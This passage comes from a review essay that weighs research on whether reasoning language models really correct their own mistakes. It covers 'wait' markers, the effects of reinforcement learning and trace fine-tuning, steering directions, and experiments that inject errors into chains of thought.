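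The split was less extreme with traces from DeepSeek-R1. First answers accounted for 2.65 points of the 3.8-point gain, and later correction accounted for the other 1.15, or about 30% of the gain instead of 7%.

Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by comparing checks that use a new method with checks that repeat the old one. Their experiment was also unlikely to teach the model to correct mistakes, because they selected traces in which the right answer appeared repeatedly.

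A second experiment dealt with that objection. For each of about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one Qwen3-8B trace with at least one corrective reflection and another in which every candidate answer was right. They built five training sets in which the share of problems with corrective traces ranged from 0 to 100%.

Raising the share of corrective traces made almost no difference. After a wrong candidate, the next candidate was right 5.0 to 5.9% of the time for Llama and 3.6 to 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend as the share rose. This fits the earlier evidence that models learn little about correcting their own mistakes from examples of another model correcting its mistakes.

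The comparison that most weakens the first view is between models before and after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues made this comparison for two models. After reinforcement learning, MiroMind-M1-RL-7B's first answers were 7.7 points more accurate, but its gain from later reflection had grown by only 0.1 points. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. If reinforcement learning mainly taught models to correct finished answers, the gain from reflection should have grown much more.

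Both models had learned from reasoning traces before this training began, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect in zero-RL. The result also depends on where the researchers started counting.

### Revision before the first answer

Kang and colleagues count only the text after the first candidate answer as reflection, but most of a trace comes before it. On average across the benchmarks, Qwen3-8B wrote about 7,900 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,300 after it. On AIME 2025, it wrote more than 12,000 tokens before the first candidate.

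The method treats all the text before the first candidate answer as forward reasoning, even if the model spent much of it retracting steps and changing approach. In the worked example in the first section, the model switches approach in line 2 and corrects its arithmetic in line 3, both before its first candidate answer. If the rest of its working had been right, the method would have recorded a correct first answer and missed the correction in line 3.

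Reinforcement learning could have taught the MiroMind models to catch errors before reaching a first answer, and the measured improvement would still have appeared entirely in their first answers. That finding is therefore compatible with both views. The evidence against self-correction applies only to revising complete answers.

Counting reflection only from the first candidate answer also affects the paper's claim that models reflect more on easier problems. Most of the eight models stated more candidates per trace on MATH-500, the easier benchmark, than on the AIME. But all eight wrote more tokens after the first candidate on AIME 2024, and harder problems also give models more opportunity to revise before they state any answer.

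Other definitions avoid this gap. *FoE* (2026) counts each continuous passage of explicit checking or self-doubt, including those inside the first solution. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) classifies every step separately, whether or not the model has proposed an answer. But it requires an explicit comment on the reasoning, such as "I may have made a mistake", so it could miss a quick repair like the one in line 3.

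### Changes of strategy during training

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in a trace. They used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to train Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics.

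Every 50 steps, they had the current version of each model attempt the test problems eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token. This gave them more than a million traces. They counted a trace as containing a "shift" if it included a phrase such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially changed its plan, and they counted doubtful cases as no shift. GPT-4o matched the majority view of human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, although pairs of annotators agreed only about 70% of the time.

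The study found shifts in 6.31% of traces. About 70% of those traces came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, while only about 3% of mathematics traces had a shift. The separate results for each task are more informative than the overall comparison, which is misleading because Rush Hour accounts for so many of the shifts. In that comparison, traces with a shift were right 6.6% of the time and the others 29.0%.

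| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Difference, controlling for the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% | −8.3 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% | −5.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +3.3 points (not significant) |
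| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% | About zero |

In mathematics, traces with a shift were much less accurate than traces without one. The last column comes from a regression that compares attempts at the same problem. This cuts the gap by more than half for each model, to 5 to 8 points, because hard problems produce both more shifts and more wrong answers. Shifts also didn't become helpful as training went on.

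d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also set a stricter test for an "aha" event. A model at training checkpoint k has one on problem q if three conditions hold:

1. At every earlier checkpoint i, the chance of solving the problem was low: Pᵢ(correct | q) < δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint i, shifts on the problem were rare: Pᵢ(shift | q) < δ₂.
3. At checkpoint k, traces with a shift are more accurate than traces overall: Pₖ(correct | q, shift) − Pₖ(correct | q) > δ₃.

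The thresholds δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ set how strict the test is. The events it flags were very rare. With the thresholds selected for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the test flagged between 0.05% and 0.57% of problem–checkpoint pairs in mathematics, depending on temperature.

This tests the popular idea of a sudden insight during training, but it provides less evidence about self-correction in general. A model that often corrected its mistakes from the first checkpoint onwards would fail the second condition, so its corrections would never count as "aha" events, however useful they were.

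### Small models and short traces

The training runs were also a weak test of what happened in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved only from 31.0% to 35.0% in mathematics and from 7.7% to 10.0% on crosswords, and barely improved on Rush Hour. Llama 3.1-8B made the largest gain, from 40.2% to 48.4%. Training lasted at most 1,000 steps, and in mathematics the researchers capped each response at 750 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run was about ten times as long and allowed far longer traces, and "wait" became common only late in training. A habit that takes thousands of steps and long traces to develop would not have appeared in these runs.

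D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 to see whether the pattern held in a stronger model, but their paper gives two different shift rates. The rate is 0.40 to 0.60% of traces in the main text but 4.70 to 5.17% in the appendix, based on 188 to 207 shifts among 4,000 traces at each temperature.

The higher figures are probably the current ones. The rates in the main text, including 2.20 to 3.00% for GPT-4o, all correspond to whole numbers of traces out of 500, which suggests an earlier run with one attempt per problem. The appendix also describes DeepSeek-R1's Rush Hour results as not yet available, although its table includes them. The researchers seem to have updated the tables but left some of the text unchanged.

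Neither rate is a good guide to how often DeepSeek-R1 normally changes course. Even without a shift, it solved only 53 to 56% of the problems, whereas in Kang and colleagues' tests a later version, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved 98.4% of the same set. The 750-token limit in the study's mathematics prompt may explain the low score, since the researchers report using an identical prompt format for DeepSeek-R1. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the later version needed about 2,200 tokens on average to reach its first candidate answer. GPT-4o was also given at most 4,096 characters of each trace, so it would have missed any later shifts.

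### Why failing attempts contain more shifts

A larger problem affects every comparison between traces with and without revision. A model may revise because its attempt is already going wrong, in which case the traces with revision would be less accurate even if revising helped.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem. Sixty will end in the right answer. The other 40 have gone wrong, and each has a 10% chance of recovering if the model carries on as before. In 20 of those 40, the model changes its approach, which raises the chance of recovering to 30%.

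Six of the 20 attempts with a shift then succeed (30%), compared with 62 of the 80 without one (77.5%). Shifts appear to lower accuracy by 47.5 points, yet they raised the expected number of right answers from 64 to 68. Controlling for the problem makes no difference, because all 100 attempts are at the same problem. The true effect depends on how the attempt was going just before the shift, which the regression doesn't measure.

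The "aha" test has the same weakness because its third condition requires traces with a shift to be more accurate than traces overall. In this example, shifts triple the chance of success but still fail the test.

*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, and two models derived from it by reinforcement learning. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, responses with phrases such as "re-evaluate" were right about 19 to 20% of the time, compared with 25 to 28% for all responses. The paper suggests that the re-evaluation may be illusory. But it didn't compare responses to the same problems, so the difference could arise only because such phrases appear more often on harder problems.

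Some of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's own results suggest that selection matters. They averaged the model's uncertainty about its next token over each trace, then separated the most uncertain fifth of traces from the rest. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in mathematics, traces with a shift were 22.9 points less accurate than those without one in the more confident group, but only 7.4 points less accurate in the most uncertain group. When they controlled for the problem, the difference in the uncertain group was no longer statistically significant.

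This would be expected if uncertain attempts often failed anyway, since a shift would then do less to distinguish them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the average includes text written after the shift, and the shift itself may have changed how uncertain the model was. A cleaner test would start from the same unfinished trace and compare what happens with and without the shift. The closest the study came was prompting models to reconsider after a first attempt. In mathematics, this made both Qwen models more accurate and Llama 3.1-8B less accurate.

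## The case that models inherit revision from their training data

Reasoning models may have learned to write "wait" before reinforcement learning began. Their training data includes worked solutions, discussions between people and, increasingly, reasoning traces from other models. All of these contain examples of revision.

Researchers who favour this explanation claim that base models can already correct some mistakes, that the words models use to introduce a correction come from training data, and that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a model could learn to write "wait" from its training data without learning to correct its mistakes.

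### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained. They gave it 500 questions from the MATH training set, using DeepSeek's own template, and counted self-reflection by combining a keyword search with a language model's judgement. They found a fair amount of self-reflection in its answers. Nearly all the other base models they tested, from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families, reflected too.

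Not all of the published examples show revision. On a question about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of elements in the first n rows. On another question, it decided to check for an error after an equation gave no valid solution. In a trigonometry problem, it wrote "Aha!" only to introduce an idea, which isn't revision.

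These results rule out the simplest account of the R1-Zero run, in which reinforcement learning created reflection from nothing. Reinforcement learning could still have made reflection more frequent or more useful. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model on the same questions, but that more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. The accuracy finding has the selection problem described in the previous section, since a model may reflect more when an attempt is already failing.

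They also questioned whether longer responses indicate more reflection. GRPO divides each response's contribution to training by its length, so each token's weight is proportional to Aᵢ / |oᵢ|, where Aᵢ is the response's score and |oᵢ| is its length in tokens. In a wrong response with a score of −0.58, each token has a weight of −0.00058 if the response is 1,000 tokens long, but only a quarter of that if it is 4,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones, which could make wrong responses longer even if the model learns nothing about checking its work.

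### Self-correction during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for self-correction earlier, during pretraining. It tested 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on six sets of questions covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

For each question, the researchers gave the model reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added "Wait," and let the model continue. In one condition, the reasoning was mostly sound but contained errors planted with the help of a stronger model. In the other, the reasoning came from the tested model's own failed attempt.

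The models recovered from planted errors at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of model version and question set, and from their own errors in 154. Some sets had thousands of questions, so a single success is less informative than the trend during pretraining. Accuracy after planted errors rose with the logarithm of training compute, with an average correlation of 0.76.

For the models' own errors, the correlation was much weaker on several sets (0.26 on GSM8K and 0.09 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions). But the share of responses that acknowledged a mistake rose with more pretraining, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.88 on five of the six sets. More pretraining seems to have improved the models' ability to acknowledge mistakes more than their ability to fix them. These questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that every version of a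 given size had got wrong.

The researchers wrote the "Wait," themselves, so they also tested what it contributed. On a cleaned-up version of GSM8K with planted errors, they compared it with no prompt at all and with "Wait, I made a mistake". The accuracy after "Wait," closely followed

e × a₁ + (1 − e) × a₀,

where e is the share of responses in which the model went on to acknowledge an error, a₁ is its accuracy after the explicit admission, and a₀ is its rate of silent recovery with no prompt. The word therefore helped to the extent that it led the model to acknowledge a mistake. Even with no prompt, the models recovered more often as pretraining went on.

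These experiments show that a model can continue sensibly after "Wait," but it may still almost never write the word unprompted. Kou and colleagues report that the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model writes it only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens.

### Qwen, Llama and the Countdown game

Base models also differ in how much they revise, which may affect what they gain from reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, players given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach a target of 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

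After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. Both models scored poorly at the start, but Qwen began to write longer responses and improve quickly at around step 30.

GPT-4o-mini counted four habits in the models' responses: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. Even the far larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

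Gandhi and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that appears in successful attempts. Their training settings (256 puzzles per step and four attempts at each) imply about 256,000 attempts per run. A behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts would probably never appear in such a run, let alone be rewarded.

To test this explanation, they changed the models' habits before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written using particular habits, a step they call priming. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had, or more. Priming with empty chains of thought, or with filler text of the same length as the real examples, left it at about 30 to 35%. More room to write was therefore not enough without examples of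 the habits.

Llama did equally well after reinforcement learning whether the researchers had primed it with correct solutions or only with wrong ones that showed the same habits. When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened its checking and backtracking but weakened its use of subgoals and backward reasoning.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers changed one model's starting habits and kept the later training the same. But every set of examples with real reasoning included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether another habit would have been enough without backtracking. Countdown also favours trial and error, so backtracking may matter less in other tasks.

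Gandhi and colleagues also continued the pretraining of two copies of Llama, each on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text. The first copy's text contained many examples of the four habits, and the second's contained almost none. After reinforcement learning, the first copy performed about as well as Qwen, while the second improved little. Both sets of text came from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages in which checking and backtracking were rare. Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten the pages as questions, thoughts and answers, with instructions to include the habits in the first set. The experiment shows that suitable text can prepare a model to improve through reinforcement learning, but not that ordinary web pages would.

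### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues collected MATH-500 solutions from 120 models and counted "wait" in all its spellings. Base models that almost never write the word provide a direct test of whether reinforcement learning introduces it.

In 17 of 18 zero-RL runs on nine such base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across all 18 runs. The table compares some of these runs with other kinds of training.

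| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy, before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8%, 91.4% | 0, under 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (SimpleRL-Zoo) | Zero-RL | 21.4%, 75.8% | 0, under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2%, 79.0% | Under 0.01, 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | 35.8%, 89.5% | Under 0.01, 3.25 |
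| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1%, 35.7% | 0.04, 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Zero-RL | 52.3%, 84.9% | 5.07, 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B | Zero-RL | 65.8%, 76.4% | 4.95, 6.62 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B were both trained from Qwen2.5-32B and scored within two points of each other. Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens, while the DeepSeek model wrote it more than three times per thousand tokens, so high accuracy on these problems doesn't require the word. The base model's score of 10.8% partly reflects an unsuitable prompt template, which makes Open-Reasoner-Zero's gain look larger than it was.

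Fine-tuning on reasoning traces usually introduces "wait". Of 14 models trained this way from base models that did not use it, 13 came to use it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, used it about 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens and favoured "but" and "perhaps" as sentence openers. Models trained on traces can therefore differ in which markers they use.

The published intermediate versions of OLMo-3 show that the word's frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. The timing suggests that the traces were the source but doesn't prove it, because other parts of the data also changed and nobody has repeated the stage without the traces.

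General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the exception among the 18 zero-RL runs. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, but the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suggest that the base model had a latent tendency to use the word, because Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with more reasoning and synthetic text. They could not establish whether that text included reasoning traces. With the same training recipe, the larger Qwen3-14B reached only 0.04 per 1,000 tokens.

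The total of 18 excludes released models that scored less than half their published accuracy in the new tests, or that ran out of space in at least a fifth of their responses. The researchers added this rule after seeing some of their results. Without it, 22 of 23 runs stay below the threshold, so the exclusions do not explain the finding.

A more serious limitation is that counting markers such as "wait" misses revision done without them. In the Countdown experiments, Qwen at first wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later in training it tried one combination after another without comment until it found the answer. The 17 runs show that zero-RL seldom introduces "wait", but they don't show how often it teaches a model to revise.

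The reinforcement learning runs also covered only models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics in English. DeepSeek-V3-Base is about twenty times the size of the largest. Kou and colleagues mention a 2026 report of self-verification emerging during zero-RL in a trillion-parameter model, but the report doesn't include how often the base model already used the markers. The test is also becoming harder to repeat on new models, since all four Qwen3.5 base models in the study already write "wait", at rates of about 0.9 to 2 per 1,000 tokens.

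### How reinforcement learning changes the word

When a base model already writes "wait", reinforcement learning can make the word more or less frequent, depending on the training recipe. The released zero-RL versions of OLMo-3 and MiMo both use it more than their base models do. But when Kou and colleagues applied their own version of GRPO to the same OLMo-3 base, the rate after 400 steps was 0.81 times its starting value, compared with 1.58 times in the released run.

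Their version left out the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. Adding a small penalty did not reproduce the released run's increase, so the reason for the difference is unknown. In OLMo-3 Think, where reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on traces, the rate rose only from 3.9 to 4.5.

OLMo-3's use of "wait" also changed in form during the released zero-RL run. The share of uses written with a capital letter and a comma ("Wait,") fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, and the average length of sentences beginning with the word fell from 11.8 to 6.1 words. The share of repetitions, such as "Wait, wait", almost doubled.

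The model solved one problem both before and after training. It used "wait" 10 times before training and 36 times after, although the second trace was only about a quarter longer. The base model asked "Wait, is that correct?", while the trained model also wrote lines such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restated a value that was already right. This looks like the confirmatory revision discussed in the previous section, but the same training run looks better in a test with injected errors, which the next section covers.

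Reinforcement learning can also remove "Wait" completely. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait,", then trained it with GRPO. They had predicted that reinforcement learning would make the word more frequent. The fine-tuned model used it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model never used it in more than three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

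Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward, so training could have removed "wait" just by making responses shorter. The researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and looked only at responses that finished. The rate of "wait" still fell from 7.45 to less than 0.01.

This seems to conflict with the Countdown results, in which reinforcement learning strengthened the backtracking that Llama had learned from examples. The difference may be that the Countdown examples showed a search in which failed attempts were abandoned, whereas short, correct solutions may have taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write "wait" without teaching it to do anything useful afterward. If so, reinforcement learning removed the word because, unlike Llama's backtracking, it didn't lead to more right answers. The models and tasks also differed, so this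 explanation needs a direct test.

### A direction that affects only the reasoning model

Word counts can't show what a base model represents internally, so Ward, Lin and colleagues studied activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes each token (*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, 2025). They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it that DeepSeek fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1.

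GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences in 300 reasoning traces. The researchers then ran the base model on the same text and recorded its activations shortly before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. They computed a direction

v = (mean activation before backtracking) − (mean activation overall)

at the tenth of the model's 32 layers. Adding a multiple of v to a model's activations while it writes is called steering.

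Steering with the direction v made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often but had no such effect on the base model, even though v was computed from the base model's activations. A similar direction computed from the reasoning model (its cosine similarity with v was 0.74, where 1 means the same direction) didn't make the base model backtrack either. Random noise made the reasoning model write "wait" only slightly more often. The direction v didn't directly raise the probability of the marker words, so it probably affects an earlier step in the process.

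Ward and colleagues infer that the base model already represents something that tends to come before backtracking, and that fine-tuning taught the reasoning model to backtrack in response to it. What it represents is unclear. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, they report that they considered whether it was uncertainty, but that their tests were inconclusive.

The direction explains only part of the behaviour. It was active through much of the text, including places where the model didn't backtrack, and some backtracks happened without it. The experiment used one pair of models, and the reasoning model had been trained on another model's traces. The result therefore supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses what a base model has learned, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning does the same.

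### Learning when to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared both kinds of training by trying to rebuild reasoning models from their base models, using nine pairs of models.

1. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds, based on its activations.
2. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards that sort of reasoning.
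3. They let the base model write. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

The base model with this steering is called the hybrid. Its success is the share of the accuracy gap that it closes:

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

On MATH-500, the base model for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%, so the hybrid closed about 60% of the gap. Across three sets of mathematics problems, the average share of the gap closed was about 76% for four models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for four that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on traces. In the reinforcement learning pairs, steering affected only about 5 to 12% of tokens. When the kind of reasoning was chosen at random in the two pairs tested, the share of the gap closed fell from about 77% to between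 20 and 28%, so the choice of vector mattered.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills its base model already has, while fine-tuning on traces also changes the skills themselves. The hybrid gained almost nothing for the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied. The two results are compatible, because a base model could represent something that comes before backtracking without being able to backtrack effectively.

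The hybrid's results don't isolate what the base model can do, because the hybrid relies on the finished reasoning model at every token and the researchers trained the steering vectors to reproduce that model's choices. On the two harder sets of problems, the hybrid closed only about 49 to 60% of the gap for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that poor steering vectors may partly explain the low figure for fine-tuned models.

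Their evidence on backtracking is indirect. The four models trained with reinforcement learning all belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, whose 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions almost never write "wait", according to Kou and colleagues. The recovery scores also combine every kind of reasoning. To test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model when to backtrack, researchers would need to steer for backtracking alone and measure how much of the accuracy gap that closes.

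## Do models revise when there is an error to find?

If models have learned to correct themselves, they should revise more often after a mistake than after a correct step. This is hard to test in natural traces, because researchers don't know in advance which steps are wrong, and hard problems produce both more mistakes and more revision. Researchers can avoid both difficulties by taking some correct reasoning, making one step wrong and letting the model continue. If they also let it continue from the unaltered copy, any consistent difference between the continuations must come from the change.

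These tests can still mislead about how models handle their own mistakes. A planted error often contradicts the question or an earlier line, so a model may be able to find it by rereading. A model's own mistakes can be harder to spot, as the multiplication and Sudoku experiments showed. Another model usually writes the planted error, so its style may differ, which could either alert the model being tested or disrupt its usual behavior.

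### Hits and false alarms in OLMo-3

Kou and colleagues tested whether revision markers signal errors. For each problem, they prepared a series of correct steps and a copy containing one arithmetic error. They had OLMo-3 7B continue both versions and checked whether a marker appeared within two sentences.

The hit rate (HR) is the probability of a marker after an error, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the probability of one after a correct step. A high hit rate means little by itself, since a model that wrote "wait" after every step would score 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, combines the two rates into

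d′ = z(HR) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FA)],

where z converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the marker separates errors from correct steps, and it is zero if the marker is equally common after both. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the model is to write the marker at all. The table gives the results for "wait" alone.

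| Measure | Base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error (hit rate) | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after a correct step (false-alarm rate) | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

As "wait" became more common, its hit rate rose by 27 points and its false-alarm rate by only 5.5. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors. The pattern was similar when they counted any revision marker, with d′ rising from 0.57 to 1.09.

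This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can improve error detection as well as add reflective words. But the base model already wrote "wait" more than twice as often after errors, so training strengthened an existing ability. Reinforcement learning made much less difference to the OLMo-3 Think models, which developers had first fine-tuned on traces. For any marker, d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter version and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

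The zero-RL result comes from one training run, and all the planted errors were in arithmetic. It also covers only whether a word appears. A model could write "wait" after a wrong sum and still keep the sum.

Even after training, "wait" is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. If a share e of steps is wrong, Bayes' rule gives

P(error | "wait") = e × HR / [e × HR + (1 − e) × FA].

Suppose one step in ten is wrong. Before training, the probability that a step followed by "wait" is wrong is 0.0471 / (0.0471 + 0.1791), or about 21%. After training, it is 0.0737 / (0.0737 + 0.2286), or about 24%, so roughly three out of four uses of "wait" would still follow a correct step. The chance that a step without a "wait" is wrong falls from 6.8% to 3.8%, which makes the absence of the word better evidence that a step is correct.

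### Recovery in nine reasoning models

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested whether models go on to fix the error. They used nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including QwQ-32B and several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They tested them on problems that every model had already solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic.

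The researchers cut each model's own successful traces at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and changed them in one of seven ways. The model then continued from each altered text eight times, producing about 2.9 million continuations in total.

A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models were robust on close to 100% of problems for most of the changes. In one comparison, with the change made 30% of the way through the trace, QwQ-32B was robust on 99.3% of problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 94.0% and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 65.3%. Early changes did more harm than late ones.

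The larger models also coped with repeated errors. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.9%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

Some of the smallest model's failures may not have been caused by the inserted text, because a model that solves a problem once can fail on it the next time. The test may also have been too easy for the larger models, because they could all solve the problems, and so could a much weaker model.

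Some of the supposedly wrong steps may have been correct. In the paper's example problem, writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the original number. In the supposedly wrong step, the new number is 500 plus the original, and this is 12 less than nine times the original. Both statements are correct. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote these steps on request, and whenever it wrote a correct one, the tested model had no error to recover from.

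A model can also recover without finding the error, by ignoring the faulty step and solving the problem again. Von Recum and colleagues therefore also used BIG-Bench Mistake, an existing benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a given chain of thought. Its five tasks cover brackets, logical deduction, arithmetic, tracking objects and sorting words. QwQ-32B found the first wrong step in 53 to 95% of cases, depending on the task, while GPT-4, which isn't a reasoning model, found it in 17 to 62%.

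Reasoning models didn't do better on every task. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored below GPT-4 on logical deduction and word sorting, although GPT-4 had worked examples in its prompt. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 50.8% on word sorting, against 2.8% for the ordinary version, but the two versions scored nearly the same on arithmetic. The benchmark also instructs the model to look for a mistake, and a model writing its own trace gets no such instruction.

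### Doubt after an interruption

Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to label expressions of doubt in the 20 sentences after each change to a reasoning trace. In unaltered traces, it labelled 15.3% of sentences as expressing doubt. The rate rose sharply after irrelevant or misleading text, rose least after harmless changes, and returned to normal within about five sentences. When they inserted an invented mathematical fact, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the conditions in the problem. It also wrote "Wait" when they inserted a correct step from another model, but then confirmed the step and moved on.

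The spike is more reliable than the 15.3% baseline, much of which may be false alarms. In a validation set, the labelling model wrongly marked 12% of ordinary sentences as doubtful.

Doubt was slightly more common in continuations that reached the right answer. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important part of recovery, based mainly on a test in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrased the whole trace up to the cut. Paraphrasing reduced doubtful sentences to 6.8% of the text. The reasoning models continued in the same confident style, with 7.6% doubtful sentences, and paraphrasing lowered their accuracy more consistently than any other change.

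However, the paraphrases changed more than the amount of doubt. They replaced the model's usual style throughout, while the other changes affected only the latest step. GPT-5.1, used as a grader, also judged that 2 to 8% of the sampled paraphrases didn't preserve the reasoning. The drop in accuracy may have come from the lost doubt, but it could also have come from unfamiliar wording or missing details.

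The next table shows how each change affected trace length, not counting the inserted text. The last column shows the gain in robustness, in percentage points, from adding "Wait" straight after the change. These gains are averages across models on the logic problems, and the ranges cover the five cutting points.

| Change to the trace | Length, QwQ-32B | Length, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Gain from adding "Wait" |
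|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +8% | 0% | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | −44% | −60% | 0.2 to 3.0 |
| Random characters in the latest step | +6% | +34% | 0.6 to 2.2 |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +167% | +124% | 1.4 to 3.2 |
| Wrong step | +16% | +9% | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Invented mathematical fact | +18% | +15% | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Opening of an unrelated trace | +35% | +21% | 6.6 to 20.5 |

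Recovering from a wrong step added fairly little length to most models' traces, and irrelevant prose added far more. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was an exception. Its traces became about five times as long after a wrong step, but they also did so after a correct step, so the error wasn't the cause.

Adding "Wait" after a wrong step gained less than one point because the models were already recovering from most of these errors. It produced large gains when the inserted text had started the model on a different subject.

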